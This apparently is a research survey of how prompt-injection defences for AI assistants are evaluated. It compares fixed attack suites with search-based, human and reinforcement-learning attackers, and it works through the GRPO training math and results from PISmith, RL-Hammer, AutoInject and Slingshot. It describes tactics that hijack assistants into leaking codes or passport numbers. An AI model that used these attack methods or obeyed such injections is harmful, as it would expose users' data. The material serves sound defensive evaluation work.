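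People did better still, breaking every challenge in the competition, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. That comparison favours the people, because many worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

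A defence that somebody eventually breaks may still slow attackers down. In one competition task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. But on GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, MELON made no clear difference. In the Spotlighting challenge, the attack success rate was clearly higher with the defence than without it in three of the six model settings.

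### Three causes of a low score

A fixed suite may give a low attack success rate because the defence is strong, because the developer fitted the defence to the attacks in the suite, or because the attacks are old and no longer work on recent models, even without the defence. Testing the same model without the defence helps to separate these causes, as Nasr and colleagues did on AgentDojo.

| System | Fixed attack | Search attack |
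|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini with PromptGuard | 0% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% |
| The same model after MetaSecAlign training | 5% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack was out of date for GPT-5 Mini and never succeeded with any of the seven defences tested on that model, including PromptGuard. A developer who installed PromptGuard could truthfully report a 0% attack success rate, but the filter would not be the reason for it. The search attack succeeded just as often with the filter as without it.

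MetaSecAlign is a better example of overfitting. The fixed attack still worked on the original Llama model 35% of the time, so it wasn't obsolete against that model, and MetaSecAlign's training cut this to 5%. Against the search, the same training lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 96%, though the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. The training used template attacks from outside AgentDojo, so training on similar attacks was enough to cause overfitting, even without training on the test itself.

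PIGuard shows some real robustness, because it lowered the success rates of both the search and the fixed attack. But it also made the assistant much less useful. Gemini completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without PIGuard and 39% with it.

The 1% for Spotlighting in the larger table is also partly due to the underlying model. That test added Spotlighting to the MetaSecAlign model, which was already at 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting only reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 28%.

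When a fixed suite has a low success rate against a model itself rather than a separate defence, outsiders often can't tell whether the model was trained on the suite's attacks or the attacks are out of date, because they don't know what the developer trained it on. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attributes the failure of older tricks, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, to safety training that had largely fixed those weaknesses. Attacks that reframed the request still worked.

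### Adaptation, with or without reinforcement learning

The results of Nasr and colleagues are strong evidence for adaptive testing, but much weaker evidence for reinforcement learning in particular. Only four of the twelve defences were tested with a learned attacker, while search and human attackers broke the other eight. Of those four, only RPO was also tested with another automated method, a gradient attack, and the learned attacker did two percentage points better.

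Some of the defences that reinforcement learning broke can be broken without it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% attack success rate on both released Circuit Breakers models. They used a gradient attack on the numbers that represent the text inside the model, with three changes to the version in the defence's original evaluation. This attack requires the model's weights, so the threat model is different, but it also showed that the defence's original score was too optimistic.

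*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports one of the clearest earlier results from attacks written by people alone. CAISI staff tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. They then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on workspace tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo environments, so they weren't just fitted to the tasks used to develop them.

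The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. The average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defences against fixed attacks, yet adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time. A developer who chose a defence by its score on the fixed suite could therefore have been badly misled, though less badly than Nasr and colleagues' figures suggest.

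Nasr and colleagues explain that their attack success rates are so high because they chose the attack to suit each defence and put no practical limit on computing power. They wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defence, not how much computing that would take. Even so, when the search for an attack succeeded, it took a median of 110 queries or fewer for every combination of model and defence. They also warn against using the rates to rank defences. They followed the evaluation in each original paper, so the 100% on Circuit Breakers and the 71% on PIGuard come from different benchmarks, attacks and definitions of success.

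The researchers broke all twelve defences they tested, but this isn't an estimate of how many defences in general would break, because they left out designs such as CaMeL. In these designs, the assistant settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. They suit fewer tasks and make the assistant noticeably less useful, but in most of the researchers' scenarios an injection can't change such a plan, so the attack is bound to fail.

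### What fixed suites are good for

A fixed suite is the better tool for some jobs. When one of its attacks succeeds, that shows a weakness as decisively as any other successful attack. AgentDojo's fixed attack showed, without any need for an adaptive one, that the PromptGuard filter did very little on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack succeeded 26% of the time with the filter, compared with 30% with no defence.

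MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, built its jailbreak test around known attacks. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) first measure how often a model responds safely to plain hazardous requests. They then apply widely known jailbreaks to such requests, use the same judge to assess the responses, and report the drop in safe responses as the "resilience gap". MLCommons reported that all 39 models tested did worse under attack than on the plain requests. Goel and colleagues propose that companies set a maximum gap for each type of hazard before releasing a model, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. They present the score as one input to managing risk, not as a guarantee.

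FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues for a minimum standard. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. They rewrote most of the blocks because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts. They combined the blocks at random to make 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced attacker assembled another 500. They ran the same 1,500 jailbreaks on each leading model, without changing any in response to the results.

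A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, the random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of the 500 combinations the expert chose, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini.

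Timm and colleagues think a model that fails their tests lacks protections that other companies already use, but a model that passes may still be insecure. They expect adaptive attacks to do better against the most robust models, but left them out because running a new search for every jailbreak and every harmful request would have been too expensive.

Keeping the attacks the same also lets testers compare versions of a model. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. If the attacks had also changed, it would have been harder to tell whether the model had improved on biological threats or the new attacks were weaker in that area. A single average across all five areas could also have hidden the improvement.

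Adaptive tests should also include old attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) starts from existing attacks and searches for better ones for each defence, but it cannot return a starting attack unchanged. Against some weak defences, it scored a few points lower than AgentDojo's fixed attack, because a blunt command worked better on them than AutoDojo's subtler ones. A real attacker could use whichever worked, so the paper treats the higher of the two scores for each target as a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

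### Keeping a suite useful

The simplest protection against overfitting is to keep part of the list secret. MLCommons does this for its main safety benchmark, which has a practice set for developers and a hidden official set. But the first version of its jailbreak test takes its requests from the practice set and uses publicly known attacks, so a developer could tune a model to both.

Attacks become outdated even when they are kept secret, so others propose replacing them regularly. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. The benchmark's maintainers would add new tasks every few months, for instance by generating them from databases of newly discovered software flaws. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new test items based on how models have performed so far.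 CAISI's staff updated AgentDojo more manually, spending several days fixing bugs and adding attacker goals, such as running a malicious program on the user's computer or stealing all of the user's cloud files.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) recommends rotating hidden subsets, which keeps test items secret and replaces them over time. It also finds that benchmarks with more test items tend to stay informative for longer. A larger or newer list can reduce overfitting and ageing, but it still uses the same attacks against every defence, so it does not replace an attacker who responds to the defence being tested.

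*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) objects to frequent replacement because a constantly changing benchmark leaves no stable set for tracking progress over time. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise in JailbreakBench, a public collection that archives successful jailbreaks for later researchers to rerun and also accepts new and adaptive attacks. Maintainers could also borrow another practice from price statistics and run both the old and new lists on the same models whenever they make a change. If scores rise only on the new list, the rise comes from the change in attacks rather than from any change in the models.

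## How a reinforcement-learning attacker adapts to one defence

To train an attacker against the email assistant's defence, the developer needs a language model, which can be small, to write the injections, and a copy of the assistant with the defence switched on. Training changes only the attacker's weights, so the assistant, the defence and the judge stay the same.

Real attackers often have a fixed target too. *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues) points out that developers usually freeze a model after validating it, because retraining could introduce new faults. An attacker can then use reinforcement learning to learn the best response to the frozen model. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) distinguishes attackers trained this way from methods that train attacker and defender together.

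### One training round

1. The training program picks a case, which consists of a user's request and a goal for the attacker. For the email assistant, these might be a summary of the morning's mail and the theft of the security code.
2. The attacker model reads both and writes $K$ emails, say eight. They differ because the model draws each word at random from its probabilities.
3. The assistant handles the user's request eight times, each time with a different one of these emails in the inbox.
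4. The judge checks each run and gives a reward of 1 if the assistant sent the code and 0 if it didn't.
5. The program adjusts the attacker's weights to make emails like the successful ones more likely.

The program then moves on to other cases and goes through the whole training set several times. Write $D$ for the training set, $x$ for a user's request with the material around it, and $g$ for the attacker's goal. Let $\pi_\theta(p\mid x,g)$ be the probability that an attacker with weights $\theta$ writes the attack $p$, and $M_d(x,p)$ what the assistant with defence $d$ does when it meets $p$. Training looks for the weights that maximise the expected reward,

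$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,g)\in D}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,g)}\big[\,r(M_d(x,p),\,g)\,\big],$$

which is essentially how Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, set up the problem.

To improve the weights, the program needs the gradient of this quantity, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest. The reward comes out of the assistant as a bare number, and with black-box access nobody can compute how it would change if the email changed slightly. Fortunately, the program doesn't need to know. Changing $\theta$ alters how often the attacker writes each email, but not how the assistant reacts to it. So for a single case, with $r(p)$ for the reward of attack $p$,

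$$\nabla_\theta\sum_p \pi_\theta(p)\,r(p)=\sum_p \pi_\theta(p)\,r(p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(p).$$

The right-hand side is an average over emails that the attacker writes, so eight are enough for a rough estimate. For each email, the program computes the change in the attacker's weights that would make that email more likely, and multiplies this change by the reward.

### Comparing attempts within a group

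In practice, programs rarely use the raw reward. A success on a case where nearly everything works carries less information than a success on a hard one, so the program compares each reward with what was to be expected. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, avoided this because such networks are expensive and often unstable. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others on the same case. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

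$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

If one of the eight emails succeeds, the mean reward is $1/8$ and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful email gets an advantage of $(1-0.125)/0.33\approx+2.65$, and each failure gets $(0-0.125)/0.33\approx-0.38$. The program uses these advantages in place of the rewards, so it makes the successful email much more likely and each of the others slightly less likely.

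| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The same advantage applies to every word of an email. Suppose the successful email presented the forwarding as a routine office procedure and opened with a remark about the weather, while the failures were blunt commands. The update makes both the office framing and the remark about the weather more likely. Over many groups, remarks about the weather should appear in failures about as often as in successes, so their effects mostly cancel out. The office framing keeps appearing in successes, so it continues to become more likely.

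In the next round on a similar case, perhaps two of the eight emails use the office framing. If both succeed, each gets +1.73, and the framing becomes more common again. Later, when most emails succeed, another success changes the attacker little but a rare failure changes it a lot, which pushes it to drop unreliable variants. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing an email's probability, so one lucky group can't undo everything the attacker has learned.

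When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the attacker nothing, which is a serious problem against strong defences.

### Why the result fits one defence

Information about the defence reaches the attacker's weights only through the rewards, since the procedure gives the attacker no description of the defence.

Many versions of GRPO subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Call the starting model's distribution $\pi_0$, and fix one case. As before, $s_d(p)$ is the probability that attack $p$ succeeds against defence $d$. The attacker then maximises

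$$\sum_p\pi(p)\,s_d(p)\;-\;\beta\sum_p\pi(p)\log\frac{\pi(p)}{\pi_0(p)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$.

To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(p)=\frac{\pi_0(p)\,e^{s_d(p)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_p\pi_0(p)\,e^{s_d(p)/\beta},$$

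where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the success probability gives $s_d(p)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(p)}{\pi_0(p)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the quantity to be maximised leaves

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_p\pi(p)\log\frac{\pi(p)}{\pi^*(p)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is again a KL divergence, so it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The ideal attacker is therefore the starting model with each attack reweighted by $e^{s_d(p)/\beta}$.

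Suppose 1% of the emails that the starting model writes always work and the rest never do. With $\beta=0.2$, the working emails gain a factor of $e^5\approx148$ over the others. The attacker's success rate becomes

$$\frac{0.01\times148}{0.01\times148+0.99}\approx60\%.$$

The success rate is very sensitive to $\beta$. It is about 7% at $\beta=0.5$ and over 99% at $\beta=0.1$. It also depends on the starting model, because reweighting can only raise the probability of attacks that model could already write. If one email in 10,000 had worked at the start, the ideal attacker at $\beta=0.2$ would succeed about 1.5% of the time.

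The exponent contains $s_d(p)$, which comes from this defence's responses, so training against a different defence produces a different attacker. Suppose another 1% of the starting model's emails fail against this defence but would work against a competitor's. Training reduces their share to 0.4%, because the emails that work here now make up a larger share. If no other emails work against the competitor's defence, the trained attacker succeeds less often there than the untrained one.

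Wen and colleagues' results with RL-Hammer, their GRPO attacker, show a similar pattern. They trained separate attackers against different models and tested each attacker on the other models, using 100 test cases from InjecAgent. The table includes an untrained model and an attacker trained only against Llama 3.1 8B. The other attackers trained against Llama as well as their own target models, and because Llama was easy to attack, it gave them early successes.

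| Attacker trained against | MetaSecAlign 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 99% | 11% | 4% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 56% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 63% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 2% | 8% | 83% |

The attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time against that model and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The untrained attacker succeeded 3% of the time against Claude, though a difference of three cases in a hundred could be chance. GPT-4o and Gemini seem to share some weaknesses, since attackers trained against either model succeeded more than half the time against the other.

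The results on MetaSecAlign are the clearest evidence that an attacker can adapt to both the defence and the underlying model. An attacker trained against plain Llama 3.1 8B succeeded every time against that model, but only 43% of the time against MetaSecAlign 8B, a defended model from the same family. An attacker trained against MetaSecAlign 8B succeeded 98% of the time against it and 99% of the time against the much larger 70B version, which has the same defensive training.

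For this reason, a tester who compares several defences has to train a new attacker for each. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) did this in *SecOPD* for four versions of Qwen3.6-27B, using Yin and colleagues' method. They froze each trained attacker and gave it ten attempts on each of 1,024 test cases. At least one attempt succeeded in 97.9% of cases with no defence, 94.0% with MetaSecAlign's training, 61.2% with a defence trained by GRPO, and 9.0% with their own defence, SecOPD. A combination of six fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign in only 28.9% of cases. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may succeed against SecOPD in more than 9.0% of cases.

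### How real training departs from the ideal

Actual training only approximates $\pi^*$. One reason is that GRPO rescales the rewards. A success and a failure always differ by 1 in reward, but they differ by 3.0 in advantage when one attempt in eight succeeds and by 2.0 when four do, so the weight of the reward changes during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with 0/1 rewards and shows that, under mild assumptions, the success rate settles at a level above the starting model's. Training by gradient steps stays near that level as long as the errors from sampling and optimisation are small. Those errors may be larger against a strong defence, because the program has few successes to learn from.

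Chance also affects which tactics an attacker learns. The formula has a single solution, but Wen and colleagues' training runs ended with different tactics. One attacker became polite and deferential, while another gave firm commands. Early successes probably explain much of this difference, since the attacker uses whatever works first more often, which leaves fewer attempts for other tactics.

Researchers also disagree about whether to keep the penalty. Wen and colleagues removed it because it slowed learning and limited the success rate, and they did not need to preserve the model's general abilities. Removing the penalty corresponds to letting $\beta$ shrink to zero in the formula, where the ideal attacker writes only the attacks with the highest success rate.

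Yin and colleagues split the penalty into two parts and kept only the one that rewards variety in what the attacker writes, which helps it find rare attacks. The part they dropped pulls the attacker back towards $\pi_0$, a general-purpose model not trained to break this defence. But rewarding variety alone amounts to replacing $\pi_0$ with a uniform distribution over all possible texts, most of which are gibberish. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem, and their method rewards variety only when the attacker's output varies too little.

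### Training once or searching every time

A per-case search also adapts to the defence, but it starts again for each new case. Yin and colleagues compared the number of queries that PISmith and three per-case searches sent to the target, MetaSecAlign 8B, on 1,700 test cases. PAIR refines an attack in conversation with the target, TAP explores a tree of variations and prunes the weak ones, and the third, here called Strategy, works through a library of ways to rewrite an injection. All three used the same small language model as PISmith to write attacks.

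| Method | Training | Per test case | Total | ASR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 15,000 | 10 | 32,000 | 87% |
| PAIR | 0 | 43.8 | 74,460 | 16% |
| TAP | 0 | 48.3 | 82,110 | 11% |
| Strategy | 0 | 114.2 | 194,140 | 21% |

For $n$ test cases, PISmith needs $15{,}000+10n$ queries and PAIR needs $43.8n$, so PAIR needs fewer queries below about 440 cases. 15,000 training queries would be a lot for a developer who wants to know whether an attacker can steal one particular security code. Training can also take many more attempts. Each attacker in Wen and colleagues' paper made about 99,000, by the paper's figures. Query counts also exclude the computing needed to train the attacker.

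Search also needs feedback on every case it attacks, a limitation the totals don't reflect. The stranger who emails the assistant may never see its response and may have only one chance before the user notices. A learned attacker can get its feedback in advance from a copy of the system, then write one email for the real target.

Training an attacker only helps if what it learns applies to new cases. Yin and colleagues trained PISmith's attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested it on that dataset and 12 others. On the other 12, its single-attempt success rate ranged from 61% to 97%. However, the attacker's goals in training and testing came from the same four categories, such as inserting a phishing link or faking a system failure. The researchers' instructions also suggested a tactic, which training refined. The tactic was not enough by itself, since an attacker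 with the same instructions and ordinary GRPO training averaged 5%.

The range of tasks an attacker trains on matters more when the target is harder to attack. On AgentDojo with GPT-5-nano, an attacker trained only on office tasks succeeded in 24% of single attempts. When Yin and colleagues added the GitHub tasks from AgentDyn to its training, this rose to 52%. The lower rate was partly due to the attacker's limited training, so it would have been a poor measure of how well GPT-5-nano resists injections.

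Testers can check for memorisation by holding some cases back from training. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests its attackers on 100 cases from their training set and 108 held-out ones.

The part of an attack that carries over from one goal to another may be very simple. Some of Wen and colleagues' attackers ended up putting the same sentences before and after every goal. The researchers note that anyone could copy those sentences into a template and use it without the trained model.

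### Richer feedback

A reward of 0 or 1 cannot distinguish an attack that nearly worked from one that was hopeless. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, add a score that can differ between failures. Their method, AutoInject, trains a small language model to write a short suffix for one of AgentDojo's standard injections. It keeps a record of the best suffix so far. For each new suffix, another language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, considers the goal and the user's task and judges whether the new suffix or the best one is more likely to work. The probability it gives to the new suffix becomes part of the reward,

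$$R=a\,r_{\text{attack}}+b\,r_{\text{task}}+c\,r_{\text{compare}},$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is 1 if the injection worked and $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the assistant still completed the user's request. An attack that leaves the user's task intact is harder to notice. A developer who tests a system can measure this easily, but a real attacker usually can't, so $r_{\text{task}}$ is optional. The weight $c$ shrinks as training uses up its queries.

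Suppose all eight suffixes fail and the user's task has the same outcome each time. One suffix gets a comparison score of 0.7 and the others get 0.3. GRPO gives them advantages of +2.65 and −0.38, the same as if only the favoured suffix had succeeded. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so the advantages would be the same if $c$ were a hundred times smaller. Reducing $c$ only matters in groups where the attack or the user's task succeeds in some attempts and fails in others.

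The comparison lets training continue when every attempt fails, but a misleading comparison can influence the attacker as strongly as a real success. The comparing model doesn't receive the defended system's responses. Until an attack succeeds, it favours suffixes that persuade it, which may not be the ones that get past this defence.

Wen and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they gave their attacker an extra reward for using the required format. Even when this reward had little weight, the attacker learned to follow the format instead of improving its attacks. GRPO's rescaling would explain this, because when all attacks fail, the attacker can learn only from differences in format.

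Chen and colleagues measured how much the comparison and the training each contributed on AgentDojo's banking tasks. If the attacker isn't trained, the method only samples suffixes and keeps the best one.

| Version of AutoInject | ASR on GPT-4.1-nano | ASR on GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Training and comparison | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Training without comparison | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Comparison without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
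| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-4.1-nano was so easy to attack that neither the comparison nor the training made much difference. On GPT-5-nano, the comparison added 2 percentage points without training and almost 12 with it, so the richer feedback helped mainly by giving the attacker something to learn from during training.

On all 949 AgentDojo cases, AutoInject succeeded 58.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best of six fixed templates. On GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%. The test on MetaSecAlign 70B had only 32 cases. AutoInject succeeded in seven of them (21.9%) and the best template in one (3.1%).

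AutoInject normally trains from scratch for each combination of user task and attacker goal, using up to 260 queries each time. Covering all of AgentDojo could take up to 247,000 queries. Used like this, AutoInject is close to a per-case search that stores its progress in weights. To test whether the weights helped, Chen and colleagues compared it with a search that used the same reward and number of queries but changed random parts of the best suffix. AutoInject beat this search by 3 percentage points on GPT-4.1-nano and by 24 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

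Random changes are a crude way to search. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt Nasr and colleagues' search, in which a language model proposes the variations. It came close to AutoInject on one small open-weight model and equalled it on another. But on the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, it reached 13.9%, compared with AutoInject's 36.6%. It did no better than the untrained version of AutoInject, which reached 17.4% by sampling alone. The rebuilt search used a much weaker model to propose variations than the original did, and about a third as many queries, so its low score is weak evidence of what a search with a stronger model and more queries could do.

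Chen and colleagues also tested whether AutoInject's suffixes carry over to new cases. They took suffixes from five banking cases with GPT-5-nano as the target and reused them unchanged on eight cases from all four AgentDojo environments. The suffixes succeeded 56% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0% and 25% for an RL-Hammer attacker trained on banking tasks. On GPT-5-nano, RL-Hammer did better, with 25% to AutoInject's 10%, but only because it succeeded on both banking cases and none of the other six. With eight cases, these results are only suggestive. This RL-Hammer attacker was also trained with only 3,900 queries, a small fraction of what Wen and colleagues used.

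Some of the suffixes that carried over were nonsense built around a repeated liturgical word. The most successful one worked on 70 of the 949 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on only two with GPT-5-nano. Chen and colleagues suspect that the attacker picked up the word from examples in its instructions.

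## What side-by-side comparisons have found

Yin and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of fixed, search-based and learned attacks when they tested PISmith. They ran eight attacks against MetaSecAlign 8B on 13 benchmarks, which cover question answering, document retrieval and long texts. The search-based and learned attacks all used the same small model, Qwen3-4B, to write injections, and the three learned attacks trained on the same 100 examples. Yin and colleagues then repeated the comparison on InjecAgent, where they also attacked commercial models.

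The table gives single-attempt success rates. A whole search counts as one attempt here, despite its many queries.

| Attack | Type | MetaSecAlign 8B, average of 13 benchmarks | MetaSecAlign 8B, InjecAgent | GPT-4o-mini, InjecAgent | GPT-5-nano, InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | fixed | 4% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Known templates | fixed | 7% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| TAP | search | 11% | 3% | 40% | 8% |
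| PAIR | search | 16% | 1% | 24% | 1% |
| Strategy | search | 21% | 4% | 38% | 18% |
| Plain GRPO | learned | 5% | 6% | 46% | 11% |
| RL-Hammer | learned | 48% | 98% | 94% | 86% |
| PISmith | learned | 87% | 99% | 99% | 95% |

Tests using only the fixed attacks would show MetaSecAlign stopping at least 93% of injections on the 13 benchmarks. But PISmith succeeded in 87% of its attempts, about four times the rate of the best search-based attack. With ten attempts per case, it succeeded in at least 99% of cases on every benchmark.

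Reinforcement learning alone did not produce this lead. Plain GRPO, with the same examples and instructions, did worse than all three searches and slightly worse than the templates. It was held back by a lack of early successes, a problem that RL-Hammer and PISmith both take steps to address. On GPT-4o-mini, a much easier target, plain GRPO reached 46% and beat every search.

RL-Hammer's results also varied widely around its 48% average. In one benchmark, the user tells the model to give only the answer, which makes it hard for an injection to add anything. RL-Hammer succeeded in 1% of attempts there and PISmith in 61%. On questions about research papers, RL-Hammer reached 10%, while the best search reached 24%. The defence would have looked strong to a tester who used only RL-Hammer on those two benchmarks.

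Yin and colleagues ran all the competing attacks themselves, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. Their 98% result for RL-Hammer against MetaSecAlign 8B on InjecAgent equals the figure Wen and colleagues had reported, which is a rough sign that they didn't run that attack badly.

The lead over fixed attacks is smaller when the attacker's goal takes more work. Against GPT-5-nano, PISmith succeeded in 95% of attempts on InjecAgent, where the fixed attacks never succeeded. On AgentDojo, it succeeded in 24%, compared with 2% for the best of six templates. AgentDojo, unlike InjecAgent, also requires the hijacked assistant to choose the right tool and fill in details such as the recipient's address. PISmith's first scores were well below what the method could achieve with broader training data. Such data raised the 24% to 52%, as the earlier experiments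 with GitHub tasks showed, and training on 300 examples from three datasets raised the average on the 13 benchmarks from 87% to 99%.

### A trained attacker and its untrained version

Yin and colleagues compared different kinds of attacker, whereas *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) isolated the effect of training by comparing a learned attacker, Slingshot, with the same model before training. Nellessen and Kachman adapted AgentDojo to a different threat model, in which the attacker is another AI agent with no tools of its own. It talks to the assistant directly, rather than planting anything in emails or web pages, and tries to get the assistant to do something it would normally refuse, such as handing over a customer's passport number.

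Slingshot and the untrained version of the attacker were both Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, and the target was a Qwen model with 32 billion. Slingshot trained on 70 tasks, and both versions then made 100 attempts at each of 41 other tasks. The untrained version, which was given instructions on strategy, succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, and Slingshot succeeded in 67.0%. On the tasks that each version solved at least once, the expected number of attempts before the first success was 52.3 for the untrained version and 1.3 for Slingshot. The training took 156 hours on one A100, a data-centre chip.

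In this experiment, the untrained attacker amounts to random testing. Nellessen and Kachman chose the 41 test tasks because an untrained attacker succeeded on them in at most 6% of attempts, so its score was bound to be low. They also left out tasks on which it never succeeded in 100 attempts, so random testing had already found at least one failure on every test task. Training made these rare successes frequent, which matters a great deal to an attacker with only one or two tries. The experiment cannot show whether training also finds failures on tasks where 100 random attempts find none.

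Slingshot didn't become reliable on every task either. If it had a 67% chance of success on each task, ten attempts per task would solve practically all of them, but they solved 80.4%. It must therefore be succeeding nearly every time on most tasks and rarely or never on the others.

The attacker learned to use short, impersonal commands in the style of system instructions, not the persuasion Nellessen and Kachman had expected. Allowing it up to three turns made little difference. Its highest success rate during training was 77.4%, compared with 73.1% when it had only one turn.

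They also tried the trained attacker on other models, without further training.

| Target | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, adversarial instructions | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (training target) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
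| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Slingshot's 56.0% on Gemini is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because an untrained model with no strategy reached 40.7%. On the last three models, Slingshot did worse than the untrained attacker with adversarial instructions. GPT-5 Nano refused 99% of Slingshot's attempts and 62% of the untrained attacker's. Testing an assistant built on GPT-5 Nano with Slingshot would make it look more robust than random testing would.

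### Ranking two defences

A tester who reuses one trained attacker to compare defences may rank them wrongly. Suppose one defence is weak against fake office notices and another is equally weak against fake error messages. An attacker trained against the first defence will mostly write fake office notices, so the first will look worse. If the tester had trained it against the second defence, the second would look worse.

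In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell trained a separate GRPO attacker against every version of every model. They compared two defences that train a model to treat a prompt containing an injection like the same prompt without it. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) applies this training to the model's written output, including its reasoning. Activation consistency training (ACT) applies it to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it starts to write.

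On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT against fixed injections but worse against trained attackers. On one benchmark of fixed injections, 4.4% succeeded against BCT and 29.6% against ACT, while the trained attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. Different tasks could explain part of this reversal, because the fixed figures come from text-classification problems and the trained attackers worked on general instructions. But Shah and colleagues report that BCT also did better than ACT on their fixed tests of this model overall, so the choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain all of it.

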